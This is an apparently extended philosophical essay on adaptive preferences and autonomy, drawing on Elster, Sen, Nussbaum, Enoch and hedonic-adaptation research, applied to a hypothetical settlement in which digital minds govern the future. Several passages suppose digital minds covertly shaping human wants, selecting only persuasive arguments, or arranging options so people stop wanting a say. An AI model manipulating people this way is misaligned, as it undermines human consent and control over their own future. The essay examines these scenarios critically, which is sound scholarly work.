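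Unlike the signers, who wanted something they could not keep, the great-grandchildren want nothing beyond what they have. This removes one reason for presuming that they are autonomous, but it does not show that they lack autonomy, since plenty of people with good lives want what they have.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation by others. The fox's preference changes through a process in its own mind, and nobody else intends the result. Rulers benefit when their subjects are resigned, but that alone does not show that the rulers made them so. An unintended change can also follow a deliberate choice. People who marry close off other options on purpose, and may then lose interest in those options without deciding to. Similarly, the signers of the settlement knowingly gave up their say, but may not have chosen the indifference that followed.

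### Contentment in the midst of deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation differently, to argue against measuring how well people live by their happiness or by how many of their desires they fulfil. People who face lasting deprivation cannot spend their lives grieving over it, so they learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems possible. Sen's examples include landless labourers, the long-term unemployed and housewives whose husbands dominate them. A government that asked such people whether they were satisfied might find that many were, and conclude that they needed little help. Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, the real opportunities people have to do or be something.

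Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, draws on the lives of women in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she did not see it as a violation of her rights. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, but she did not protest. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme encouraged them to examine their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

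Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he scorned them, the village women may never have wanted what they lacked. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that by adaptive preferences Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the pain of an unreachable desire. Writers on capabilities use the term more widely, to cover people who feel better off than their circumstances warrant. Like the village women, the great-grandchildren never had the wish and then lost it, but unlike them, they have plenty to eat, good health and a good education.

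This difference separates complaints that are easily confused in the village women's case. Elster objects that an adapted preference is not autonomous, because something other than the person's own judgment produced it. Sen's main complaint is that such a preference misleads anyone who uses it to measure welfare. Nussbaum adds that it can hide injustice, since people who expect nothing better do not protest, and their silence makes unfair arrangements look acceptable.

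In the village, all three complaints apply to the same women and support the same remedy. Under the settlement, one complaint could hold without the others. The great-grandchildren's satisfaction is a misleading guide to their welfare only if having a say over the future is in itself part of a good life. The complaint about injustice does not depend on their welfare, since a well-treated slave who loves his master is still a victim of slavery. The settlement may likewise have deprived people of something that was theirs by right. Whether their preference is autonomous depends on how they came to have it.

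Both remaining complaints need a standard that does not come from the contented person. Nussbaum's standard is a list of capabilities that everyone should have. Rosa Terlazzo objects that this makes the account perfectionist, meaning it judges preferences by an ideal of what is good for people. She also argues that it shows only one of two types of respect for persons. Similar worries arise whenever an outsider tells satisfied people that they want the wrong things, and the great-grandchildren would surely raise them.

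### Is adaptation itself the fault?

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but he thinks Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after we set aside the wants shaped by suspect mechanisms. This is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is to know which mechanisms to suspect.

Colburn also rejects each of Elster's ways of distinguishing adaptation from character planning. Elster describes adaptation as purely causal, but planning has causes too. He describes it as unconscious, but people rarely decide to feel hungry or sleepy, and these desires do not threaten their autonomy. He also contrasts wants that come from drives with wants that a person shapes by her preferences about what to want. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes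 but wishes that she did. That wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. An influence undermines autonomy if it is covert, meaning that it could not explain the person's preference if the person knew about it. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. They would say they want it because ice cream is good. If they found out about the frames, they would have to find their own reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that his only ground for the belief is that they are out of reach. On this account, influences that people merely happen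 not to notice do not undermine autonomy.

This suggests that we could check the great-grandchildren's preference by telling them everything about how they came to like the settlement and seeing whether they still like it for reasons they can give. The check would expose crude methods of influence, but a capable mind could choose influences that survive it. If every school offered wonderful music, mathematics and sport but hardly any political history, pupils might grow up indifferent to governing. They might stay indifferent after someone explained the curriculum to them, because they would still enjoy the music. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, so he could still object to the curriculum, but he would need a further reason.

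Colburn's account also permits some covert persuasion, which may sound alarming. A person who has failed to change her own wants could knowingly ask an expert to change them by hidden means, and Colburn would count this as character planning because she chose the change. Someone who asked a digital mind to cure her longing for political power could therefore remain autonomous. Her request would not make the same change autonomous in her great-grandchildren, who never asked for it.

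The philosopher Donald Bruckner counts any preference formed in response to a person's feasible options as adaptive, and he argues that many such preferences are rational and worth satisfying. Most people love a partner from among those they could meet and learn to enjoy the work they can get, and it would be odd to call these attachments defective. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal to separate the worthy preferences from the unworthy ones.

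Some of these everyday cases may be harmless for the reason Enoch gives, that the person has only chosen the best available option. But a man might truly come to prefer his home town to a city he could never afford, and it is hard to see why he should distrust that preference. Bruckner's position is weaker where the same pressure has shaped both the preference and the standards by which the person judges it, as with the wife who wishes she were more obedient. If the great-grandchildren reflected on the settlement, they would almost certainly approve of it, because they would be judging it by values they acquired under it.

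Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, their being adaptive cannot be the reason. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic. Suppose two women starve themselves so that their sons can overeat. One lives where custom allows little else, and the other had every alternative but followed a preacher's teaching. If the first woman's preference is a poor guide to her welfare, so is the second's, even though only the first has adapted to her circumstances.

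This seems right about welfare, and also about injustice, since a wrong done to someone does not depend on how she came to accept it. Autonomy is harder for Dorsey, because there the complaint is about where the preference came from. Elster could point out that the only reason the fox's opinion fails to justify his exclusion is that the exclusion caused it. Dorsey could answer that exclusion might also have taught the fox something true, for instance if he had watched other animals spit the grapes out. His opinion would then be a good reason not to fetch them for him. The fox's opinion is a bad one in the fable because nothing about the grapes supports it, and that would be a fault in any opinion.

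Serene Khader, who writes about development work with poor women, objects to the assumption that people with adapted preferences have lost the ability to choose. A woman who eats less so that her husband and sons can eat more may believe that her own health is unimportant. She may also be bargaining, giving up food to keep the goodwill of a family she depends on for shelter and standing. Enoch, who discusses a similar case, warns that taking away such a woman's best option without changing the conditions that make it the best adds disrespect to the harm she already suffers.

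Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences by flourishing, not autonomy. On her definition, an adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that did not support flourishing, and the person could probably be persuaded to give it up after scrutinizing it and living under better conditions. The village women's acceptance of dirty water meets all three criteria, but the great-grandchildren's contentment seems to meet none. The great-grandchildren live in better conditions than anyone today, and many people today flourish even though few have any real influence over the distant future. Khader's definition would apply only if humans needed a collective say over the future to flourish, which is a strong claim. Nussbaum's list does include political participation, but people could take part in governing their own 0.01%.

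### When someone sets the height of the trellis

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, nobody put the grapes out of reach to discourage the fox. Digital minds could decide which options humans have, what humans want, or both, and the original model of adaptive preferences covers only some of these cases.

| What the digital minds do | How people come to like the settlement | Adaptive in Elster's sense? |
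|---|---|---|
| Close off a say over the future, but leave people's wants alone | People lose interest in what they cannot have | Yes |
| Leave a say available, but shape people's wants | Schooling and entertainment make governing unappealing | No, this is manipulation |
| Close off a say and shape people's wants | Both processes work together | In part, and it would be hard to tell which part |

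Even the first row, which looks the most innocent because nobody has tampered with anyone's mind, can involve manipulation. A digital mind that can predict how people will adapt can remove an option because they will stop missing it. A vineyard owner who knows foxes well enough could raise the trellis so that the fox stops wanting grapes, then report truthfully that the fox does not want them. Elster could treat adaptation and manipulation as separate because human rulers seldom control what their subjects come to want. With good enough forecasts, a ruler can manipulate people by choosing their circumstances, and a rule against persuasive techniques would not prevent this.

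Elster's test misses the problem in the second row. People who know that they could have a say are not adapting to its absence, and if no option is missing, there is none to restore. Colburn's account does better here if the shaping is covert. Khader would judge all three rows by how well people live, and so would find little wrong with any of them.

Digital minds could also make having a say over the future truly burdensome, without removing the option or changing what people want. For example, they could put every question to a vote and attach ten thousand pages of accurate analysis to each. Sensible people would decline to take part. These people would hold no false beliefs, and their preference not to take part would survive disclosure and reflection. It would not even be adaptive, since they would be weighing real costs, like the fox who decides against the climb. If anything is wrong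 in that case, it is what the digital minds did to the alternative, not the preference.

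## Do people who adapt to hardship judge their own lives wrongly?

Sen's argument depends partly on the factual claim that people in lasting deprivation become satisfied with little. Psychologists call it hedonic adaptation when someone's happiness drifts back towards its old level after a good or bad change. Surveys can measure how far people adapt and to what. It is harder to tell whether a contented person in hard circumstances sees her own life more accurately than the outsiders who pity her.

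### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous evidence comes from Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They interviewed winners of the Illinois state lottery, people recently paralysed in accidents, and a control group. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5.

| | People | Happiness now | Remembered happiness before | Expected happiness in a few years | Pleasure in everyday activities |
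|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.77 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.82 | 3.32 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 4.41 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The accident victims were less happy than the controls, and the difference was statistically significant. Still, they rated themselves above the middle of the scale, which surprised readers. The lottery winners were slightly happier than the controls, though Replication Index (2026) notes that chance could explain so small a gap. Popular accounts often claim that the winners were no happier than anyone else and that the accident victims were as happy as able-bodied people. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that the original study supports neither claim.

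Brickman and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not measure adaptation directly. The accident victims rated their past happiness higher than the other two groups rated theirs, perhaps because the accident made their old lives look better.

Later research found a similar gap between how people with disabilities see their lives and how others see those lives. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) draws on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a list of findings compiled with disability activists, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while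 only 17% of emergency staff expected to do so if they were in the same position.

### How far people adapt, and to what

Panel surveys, which question the same people every year, let researchers compare a person's satisfaction before and after a misfortune. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas did this with a German and a British survey. The German survey had followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they acquired a long-term disability. Across both surveys, disability lowered happiness by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, and people recovered little of the loss.

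Oswald and Powdthavee used the same surveys and found more adaptation. Their British sample rated life satisfaction from 1 to 7, and they counted people as disabled only if they were unable to work. A moderate disability lowered satisfaction by 0.407 points at first, but by only 0.196 points for someone disabled throughout the previous three years, a recovery of about half. A severe disability lowered it by 0.600 points at first and 0.406 after three years, a recovery of about a third.

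Oswald and Powdthavee suspect, but cannot be certain, that they and Lucas disagree because of their statistical methods. They found adaptation when they compared each person only with the same person in other years. When they also used differences between people, which they think is closer to what Lucas did, the adaptation disappeared. Their estimates also depend on the sample. Among people who answered every year, they could not rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability. However, both studies contradict the popular belief that people always return to their old level of happiness.

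People adapt to some changes more than to others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports Lucas's finding that the extra happiness around a wedding usually fades within a couple of years. But several studies have found that people who stay unemployed do not get used to it.

Evidence on poverty bears most directly on Sen's claim. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. On a scale from 0 to 10, people just below the line rated their lives 0.138 points lower than when they were not poor. At half the poverty line, the drop was about 0.35 points, roughly as much as after separating from a spouse.

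If people adapted to poverty, this loss should shrink the longer they stayed poor. Clark and colleagues examined 8,115 spells of poverty and found that the loss stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 points from the first year to the fifth and beyond. The exception was women who were 60 or older when they became poor, who partly recovered after five years. The researchers think this may have to do with widowhood. They conclude that people at the bottom of the income distribution do not report adapting.

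This is evidence against the idea that poor people generally stop minding poverty. It is weaker evidence against Sen, because Clark and colleagues needed to know when each spell of poverty began and so left out anyone who was already poor when first surveyed. Sen's landless labourers may never have known anything else. Poverty in Germany is also much less severe than the deprivation he describes, and people who fall into it can remember better years. The signers of the settlement would resemble these Germans because they would remember having a say over the future, but their great-grandchildren would have no such memory.

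### Why patients and outsiders disagree

One explanation for high ratings is that people with serious illnesses really do feel better than outsiders expect. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods whenever a small computer beeped, at random times over a week. The patients' moods were nearly as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected the patients to feel much worse.

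Patients might instead be using the scale differently. Someone might give herself a 7 out of 10 and mean "7 for a person with emphysema". The economist George Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel describe a test of this in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (2008). People with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia, before they rated the illness. If the patients had been using the scale differently, they should have rated the other circumstances higher than people without the illness did, but they did not. They also ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the other circumstances, which a different use of the scale cannot explain.

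Loewenstein and Ubel also checked whether patients exaggerated their well-being to researchers. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from their clinic and half that it came from a local university. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction. But people do change how they use a scale. Older people, for example, have a less demanding idea of "perfect health" than young people do.

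Perhaps neither patients nor healthy people are mistaken. *It must be awful for them*, a study of how people rate health conditions, suggests that people judge a condition relative to their own current health. A healthy person sees the whole loss, while a patient takes the condition as the starting point and notices smaller changes from there.

Outsiders sometimes underestimate how bad a condition is. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people in pain rated pain as worse than people without it did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign. So outsiders can overestimate how bad a visible loss is, such as the loss of a limb, and underestimate a loss they cannot see.

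### Current and former patients

A colostomy diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people living with one how much time they would give up to have a normal bowel again if they had ten years left to live. The median answer was 18 of the 120 months. In health economics, this gives life with a colostomy a value of 1 − 18/120, or 0.85, where 1 is life in good health. Yet the patients' moods were similar to other people's. If mood were all that mattered to them, they should have been unwilling to give up any time.

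Loewenstein and Ubel think that patients care about things that mood does not reflect, including what they are able to do. The question itself may also make people concentrate on a condition they seldom think about, and so exaggerate its importance. In one experiment, people who reflected on how their feelings about past events had faded then expected life with paraplegia or an amputation to be better than they had thought. But in a later experiment, the same exercise did not significantly change how much time people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. This result counts against a similar explanation for healthy people's answers.

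*Misremembering colostomies?*, a study from the same research group, compared 95 current patients, 100 former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they valued life with one much lower than current patients did, and about the same as people who had never had one. The researchers suggest that the former patients were relying on a theory of what it must have been like rather than recalling their experience accurately.

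But current patients have also lived both ways, because they had working bowels before the operation. The two groups differ mainly in which condition they are in now. Each may have forgotten what the other condition was like, or they may have come to care about different things. So having lived both ways does not show which group is right. Likewise, people in the settlement who recovered a say over the future might look back with horror on their contentment without it, but that would not prove the contentment had been a mistake.

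Hope may prevent adaptation. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 71 patients who had just had an operation of this kind, 41 of whom expected to have it reversed. They rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 was the best life possible for them.

| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

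Patients whose colostomies could be reversed had better prospects but ended up less satisfied than those whose colostomies were permanent. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off coming to terms with a loss while they can still hope to undo it. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the start and the end of the study. The researchers also stopped including patients once their colostomies were reversed, so those still waiting at six months may have been the ones with complications.

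If the finding holds more widely, losing the power to withdraw from the settlement could make people more content with it. High satisfaction would then be poor evidence that they were right to give up that power. Digital minds that aimed only at human satisfaction would have a reason to remove it.

### Whose word counts

Doubts about what disabled people say about their lives have had serious consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disability makes life go badly has contributed to decisions to deny infants life-saving treatment and to give disabled lives less weight in healthcare priorities.

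The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", which does not by itself make a person worse off. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), she objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation, because anyone who does so must already believe that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would once have allowed people to dismiss gay men and women who said they were glad to be gay. Barnes also regards such dismissal as a testimonial injustice, the wrong of giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice against their group. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu claim that she wrongly accuses opponents of the mere-difference view of assuming what they need to prove. Barnes (2016) replies that she never made that accusation, and her objection to talk of adaptation does concern only one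 argument against her view. She adds that they overlook how discussing a marginalized group differs from discussing other subjects.

One reply is that we should believe disabled people who say they value their lives, or even their disabilities, but that this does not settle whether they would have been better off without a disability, because they may never have lived without one. Barnes can answer that able-bodied people are no better placed to make the comparison. People who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, and in the panel surveys their satisfaction fell on average. But this does not isolate the effect of disability, because all the disabled people in Oswald and Powdthavee's sample were out of work, and many probably also faced prejudice.

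Surroundings also seem to affect how people live with a colostomy. *Surviving rectal cancer at the cost of a colostomy* reports a survey of patients in ten countries. In every country except Egypt, more than 80% rated their satisfaction as good or acceptable. But 79% in Israel and 67% in Egypt felt some or a lot of embarrassment, while patients in Northern Europe generally felt less.

Respecting testimony also means believing people who say that their lives are bad. It does not require us to treat every report of contentment as undistorted. If it did, we would have to take at face value the resignation of Nussbaum's Vasanti to her husband's violence. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) considers definitions of adaptive preferences based on lost autonomy and on lost well-being, and argues that neither supports a blanket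 claim that disabled people misjudge their lives. To claim that someone does, we would have to show distortion in that particular case.

*Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) proposes a "subjectivity-first" account of such cases, which considers how a patient's preference came to make sense to them instead of assessing it in isolation. This depends on the norms and material conditions that made some options seem possible, and on how the patient interpreted them. Suppose a man refuses a home ventilator because everyone he knows who needed one ended up in an institution. A doctor who understands this will not treat his refusal as irrational, but may also see that it is partly a response to poor home care.

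This account is meant to avoid both paternalism and the view that any preference is as good as another. It is harder to apply when one party has designed the conditions people adapt to. A digital mind could fully explain why the great-grandchildren's contentment makes sense to them, because it arranged the schools, entertainment and stories that made them content.

### Liking what one believes one chose

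People also judge their situation by whether they think they chose it, and they can be wrong about that. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option someone chose for one they rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they chose between the same pairs again, they picked the face they had first rejected more often than they would have without the swap, and rated it as more attractive.

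Earlier studies found that people like an option more after choosing it. But people tend to choose what they already like, which could explain the result. The card trick avoids this problem because participants came to like a face they had turned down.

The effect also occurs with political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of people's answers to a political questionnaire to show the opposite view. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had been asked to give reasons for them. The follow-up came after only a week, and nobody's way of life was at stake. But a ruler who controlled the historical record could do something similar by telling people that their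 ancestors had chosen the settlement freely and asking schoolchildren to write essays explaining why.

### What a digital mind could infer

If people under the settlement said they were happy, a digital mind would have good reason to believe them, since the dialysis and Parkinson's studies give little support to the idea that such people are secretly miserable. But the digital mind could not conclude that they had lost nothing they cared about, because colostomy patients in good spirits would still give up a year and a half of life for a cure. People could also lack a say over the future without feeling its absence from day to day.

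Asking people what they would give up to have a say would reveal more than asking about their mood. But unlike the colostomy patients, who knew what they had lost, the great-grandchildren would be valuing something they had never had, and they might offer little for it because it was unfamiliar. If they said they were unhappy, the poverty data give no reason to expect their unhappiness to fade.

Suppose instead that people today dread living under the settlement. A digital mind could truthfully tell them that people tend to overestimate how bad a visible loss will feel, and some of them might then expect to be happier under it. But it could not conclude that their refusal was a mistake. The people who reflected on their own capacity to adapt still wanted to avoid disability as much as before, so their aversion did not come only from mispredicting how they would feel.

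A digital mind would also be more of an outsider to human life than a healthy person is to a patient's. The pain study suggests that an outsider could miss harms with no outward sign. A digital mind might correctly predict that people would smile, eat well and keep up their friendships under the settlement, yet fail to see what some of them would find hard to bear.

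## When is a preference that someone else shaped still one's own?

Even if the digital minds correctly predict that people will be happy under the settlement, people's consent to it could be defective if the digital minds made them want it. Outside influence alone can't make consent defective, because it shapes nearly everything people want. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which influences leave a preference a person's own.

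Three imaginary people, Ana, Ben and Clara, can serve as test cases. All three are ready to sign the settlement, and they would prefer it to a say over the future even if having a say took no effort.

- Ana used to want a say. Over several years a digital mind secretly changed that. It learned which moods made her receptive, chose what she saw on her screens at those moments, and made sure that politics came up when she was tired. It told no lies, and she has no idea that it did anything.
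- Ben also used to want a say, and a digital mind openly set out to persuade him otherwise. Every argument it gave him was sound and every fact was true. But it had thousands of arguments to choose from, for and against, and it used only those that it predicted would move him towards signing.
- Clara has never wanted a say, and no digital mind ever tried to persuade her of anything. Digital minds designed the schools, towns, games and jobs she grew up with. She could take part in governing, but nobody she knows does, and the idea has never interested her.

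Theories of autonomy give different verdicts on whether the wish to sign is really theirs.

| What matters | Question to answer | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Does she want to have this wish and act on it? | Own | Own | Own |
| History | Would she have accepted the way the wish developed? | Probably not own | Unclear | Probably own |
| Social conditions | Does she have real power over her own life? | Depends on the settlement | Depends on the settlement | Depends on the settlement |
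| Adequate options | Did she have good alternatives that she could take seriously? | Yes, but this may not be enough | Yes, but this may not be enough | Not own |
| Injustice | Did a wrong done to her shape the wish? | Only if the method involved some separate wrong | No | Only if she had a right to a different upbringing |
| Mechanism | Did she have the room and resources to make up her own mind? | Not own | Depends on what else he can hear | Not own, as far as governing is concerned |

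### Endorsement

On Harry Frankfurt's theory, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the desire that moves her. Ana, Ben and Clara all meet this standard. If someone asked Ana whether she was glad to have lost her taste for politics, she would say yes and mean it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a standard objection to theories of this type. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and the wish to have it, and the victim would still count as autonomous under these theories. Adding further levels does not help, because the influence that produced the desire may also have produced the approval of it, and the approval of that approval. Frankfurt's test would therefore detect only a manipulator that made Ana want the settlement but left her ashamed of wanting it.

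Enoch considers a reply on Frankfurt's behalf. If a woman in an oppressive society has no desire at any level that conflicts with her preference, then she has no self left to which the preference could be alien, so it is as much hers as any preference could be. Enoch finds this too depressing to accept if any other theory is available, since it would mean that oppression no longer harms autonomy once it is complete.

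Gerald Dworkin requires both that the person endorse the preference and that their reflection be independent of manipulation by others. This gives the expected verdict on Ana, but it depends heavily on what counts as manipulation. Enoch doubts that anyone can define manipulation without relying on moral judgments, and he adds that a list of forbidden influences would not explain why those influences belong on it. Ben's case shows the difficulty, because good barristers and skilled manipulators both choose true arguments for their effect on an audience.

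### How the preference developed

John Christman's theory makes the history of a desire decisive. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous in having a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
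3. her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Ana would almost certainly have resisted if she had seen what the digital mind was doing, so her wish is not her own. Ben's case is harder to judge. He attended closely to the arguments and did not resist them, but he did not see how the digital mind selected them. If he had seen the discarded arguments and the predictions of how he would respond, he might have stopped listening. Whether he passes depends on how much of the selection counts as part of the process, which the three conditions do not settle.

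Mele notes that the third condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. A digital mind could therefore let a desire develop fairly and then wear down the person's ability to reconsider it. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well, which would rule this out.

In 2009 Christman revised the test so that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it when reflecting critically on its history. Feeling alienated from a desire means judging it or reacting to it negatively. This version seems easier for a manipulator to satisfy. The earlier version concerned Ana's reaction while the desire was developing, when she still cared about having a say. The later one appears to concern her reaction once she has the desire, and by then she may be grateful that someone relieved her of an interest she now finds tedious.

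Paul Benson's objection to Christman applies most clearly to Clara. Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well, has many friends and leads an active life, but feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had watched it happen. Likewise, Clara would have judged her upbringing by the values it gave her, so she would have found nothing to resist.

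Christman could accept that the student and Clara are autonomous, and Enoch reports that Christman considers autonomy compatible with oppression. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also acknowledges that understanding autonomy in terms of self-reflection appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Digital minds would make this problem worse, because Ana would have to know her own history and also understand how a far more capable mind had shaped it.

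### Power over one's own life

Other philosophers think that no inner process can guarantee autonomy. According to strong substantive theories, some preferences, such as those for slavery or subservience, cannot be autonomous because of their content. If signing the settlement counted as choosing subservience, none of the three would be signing autonomously. Critics reply that proponents of these theories confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well.

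For Marina Oshana, autonomous people have actual power over the important matters in their lives. She does not judge the content of their preferences. Feudal serfs would have lacked this power even if they had loved the lord of the manor, because he controlled the routine business of their lives. A newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he wants to go back to prison.

Oshana's account concerns the position people are in, so it is little help in telling Ana, Ben and Clara apart. But it raises a question about the settlement that the other theories miss. Under the settlement, people might run their daily affairs much as they liked, but if they could do so only as long as the digital minds allowed it, they would be in the position of contented serfs. Their independence would be secure only if the digital minds were unable to take back what they had granted, so a promise would not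 be enough.

According to Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar's recent work has a related requirement that autonomous people must be able to go against oppressive norms without loss. If signing were the norm and Clara would lose her friends by refusing, her signature would be suspect. A benevolent designer could make sure that people who refused lost nothing.

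Khader objects that accounts like these make oppressed people legitimate targets of paternalism. She discusses women in India who veil partly because their income depends on a shrine, and the shrine's appeal depends on their visible purity. These women understand their situation well. An outsider who declared them nonautonomous and overrode their choice could leave them poorer without freeing them from anything. The objection is stronger when the parties are as unequal as humans and digital minds. If serious inequality of power were enough to rule out autonomy, humans might never count as autonomous, and digital minds could use that as a reason to decide for them.

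Milder theories require only that people have the right attitude to themselves. Benson imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and the science he relies on, so she comes to regard herself as incompetent. She can still reason, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer sees herself as fit to answer for her own conduct.

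Digital minds could have the same effect without a false diagnosis, because people who see them do everything better might stop thinking their own opinions matter. Carolyn McLeod argues that autonomy requires self-trust and that this trust must be justified, so people can be wrong to trust themselves. Humans might be right to doubt that they could manage an economy spread over many stars. But that would not mean their wishes about its purpose deserve no weight, and someone who drew that conclusion would have lost what Benson's patient lost.

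### Options that one could take seriously

In her thesis, *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Rosa Terlazzo argues that a preference is autonomous only if the person developed it after exposure to alternatives that were "both live and valuable". An alternative is live if it is a real possibility for the person, something she could picture herself doing. This view puts the moral requirement on a person's options and leaves her free to prefer any of them. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Terlazzo argues that this lets us criticize people's circumstances without declaring any way of life unfit for an autonomous person.

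This is the only theory so far that gives a clear reason to worry about Clara. The law allowed her to take part in governing, but she never met anyone who did, so it was not a live option for her. It had been a live option for Ana and Ben, who had cared about having a say. Terlazzo's requirement is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it does not show that Ana's preference is her own. Something else would have to explain what was wrong with the way her preference changed.

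One objection is that the alternatives need not be valuable. A man who seriously weighs several worthless ways of life before choosing one seems to have made the choice himself, whatever others think of his options. But dropping the demand for valuable alternatives would let a digital mind meet the requirement just by offering Clara ten dull alternatives to the settlement and encouraging her to think hard about each.

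Clara also differs from Ana and Ben in that the influence began in childhood. Terlazzo (2014), in *Children, Adults, and Adaptive Preferences*, criticizes other writers for considering only adults. She imagines Simone, a wealthy woman who puts up with pain and expense for the sake of beauty. Simone may see beauty as an art worth suffering for, or know that it improves her chances of finding a partner, and others should respect her judgment. Her daughter has not yet formed a view. Terlazzo argues that the aim with children should be to promote autonomy, and that adults may act paternalistically to help them learn to make considered choices.

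By this standard, the designers of Clara's world could not excuse themselves by saying that every upbringing shapes a child. They should have used their influence to widen the options she could take seriously, for example by letting schoolchildren run something that mattered. Terlazzo leaves open whether coercion would be permissible for this purpose, and how to settle conflicts with the adults around the child. If Clara's parents had freely chosen a quiet life without politics, showing Clara another way to live might interfere with their way of life.

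### Enoch's injustice criterion

Enoch agrees that the history of a preference matters, but he thinks we can pick out the troubling histories only in moral terms. He rejects theories that judge whether a preference is autonomous by its content, because people can use unjust means to replace a bad preference with a good one, and the new preference still doesn't seem quite the person's own. A preference with bad content can also be autonomous, as when a woman goes hungry for her husband out of pure love in a society where nobody expects it of her.

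Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The woman who goes hungry in a patriarchal society has such a preference, because she learned it from a social order that violates her rights. The fox in the fable does not, because nobody wronged him. But if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away, his new indifference to them would not be fully autonomous. Enoch reasons that when someone acts on a preference that injustice gave her, her life is being shaped by her oppressors rather than by herself.

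He adds that the injustice must be to the person herself, and that it counts even if other considerations justified it overall. The autonomy deficit grows with the seriousness of the injustice and with its share in causing the preference. A preference may still be autonomous if another cause would have produced it anyway. A person can also make a tainted preference her own, perhaps by learning where it came from and then endorsing it, but her motives for endorsing it must not suffer from an autonomy deficit themselves.

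The phrase "in the appropriate way" deals with cases like the kidnapped pianist. Someone is held captive for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and caused the preference, but Enoch thinks the preference is autonomous because the injustice of the confinement had nothing to do with the love of the piano. He admits he cannot say precisely which causal routes are appropriate, and relies on our ability to recognize the odd ones.

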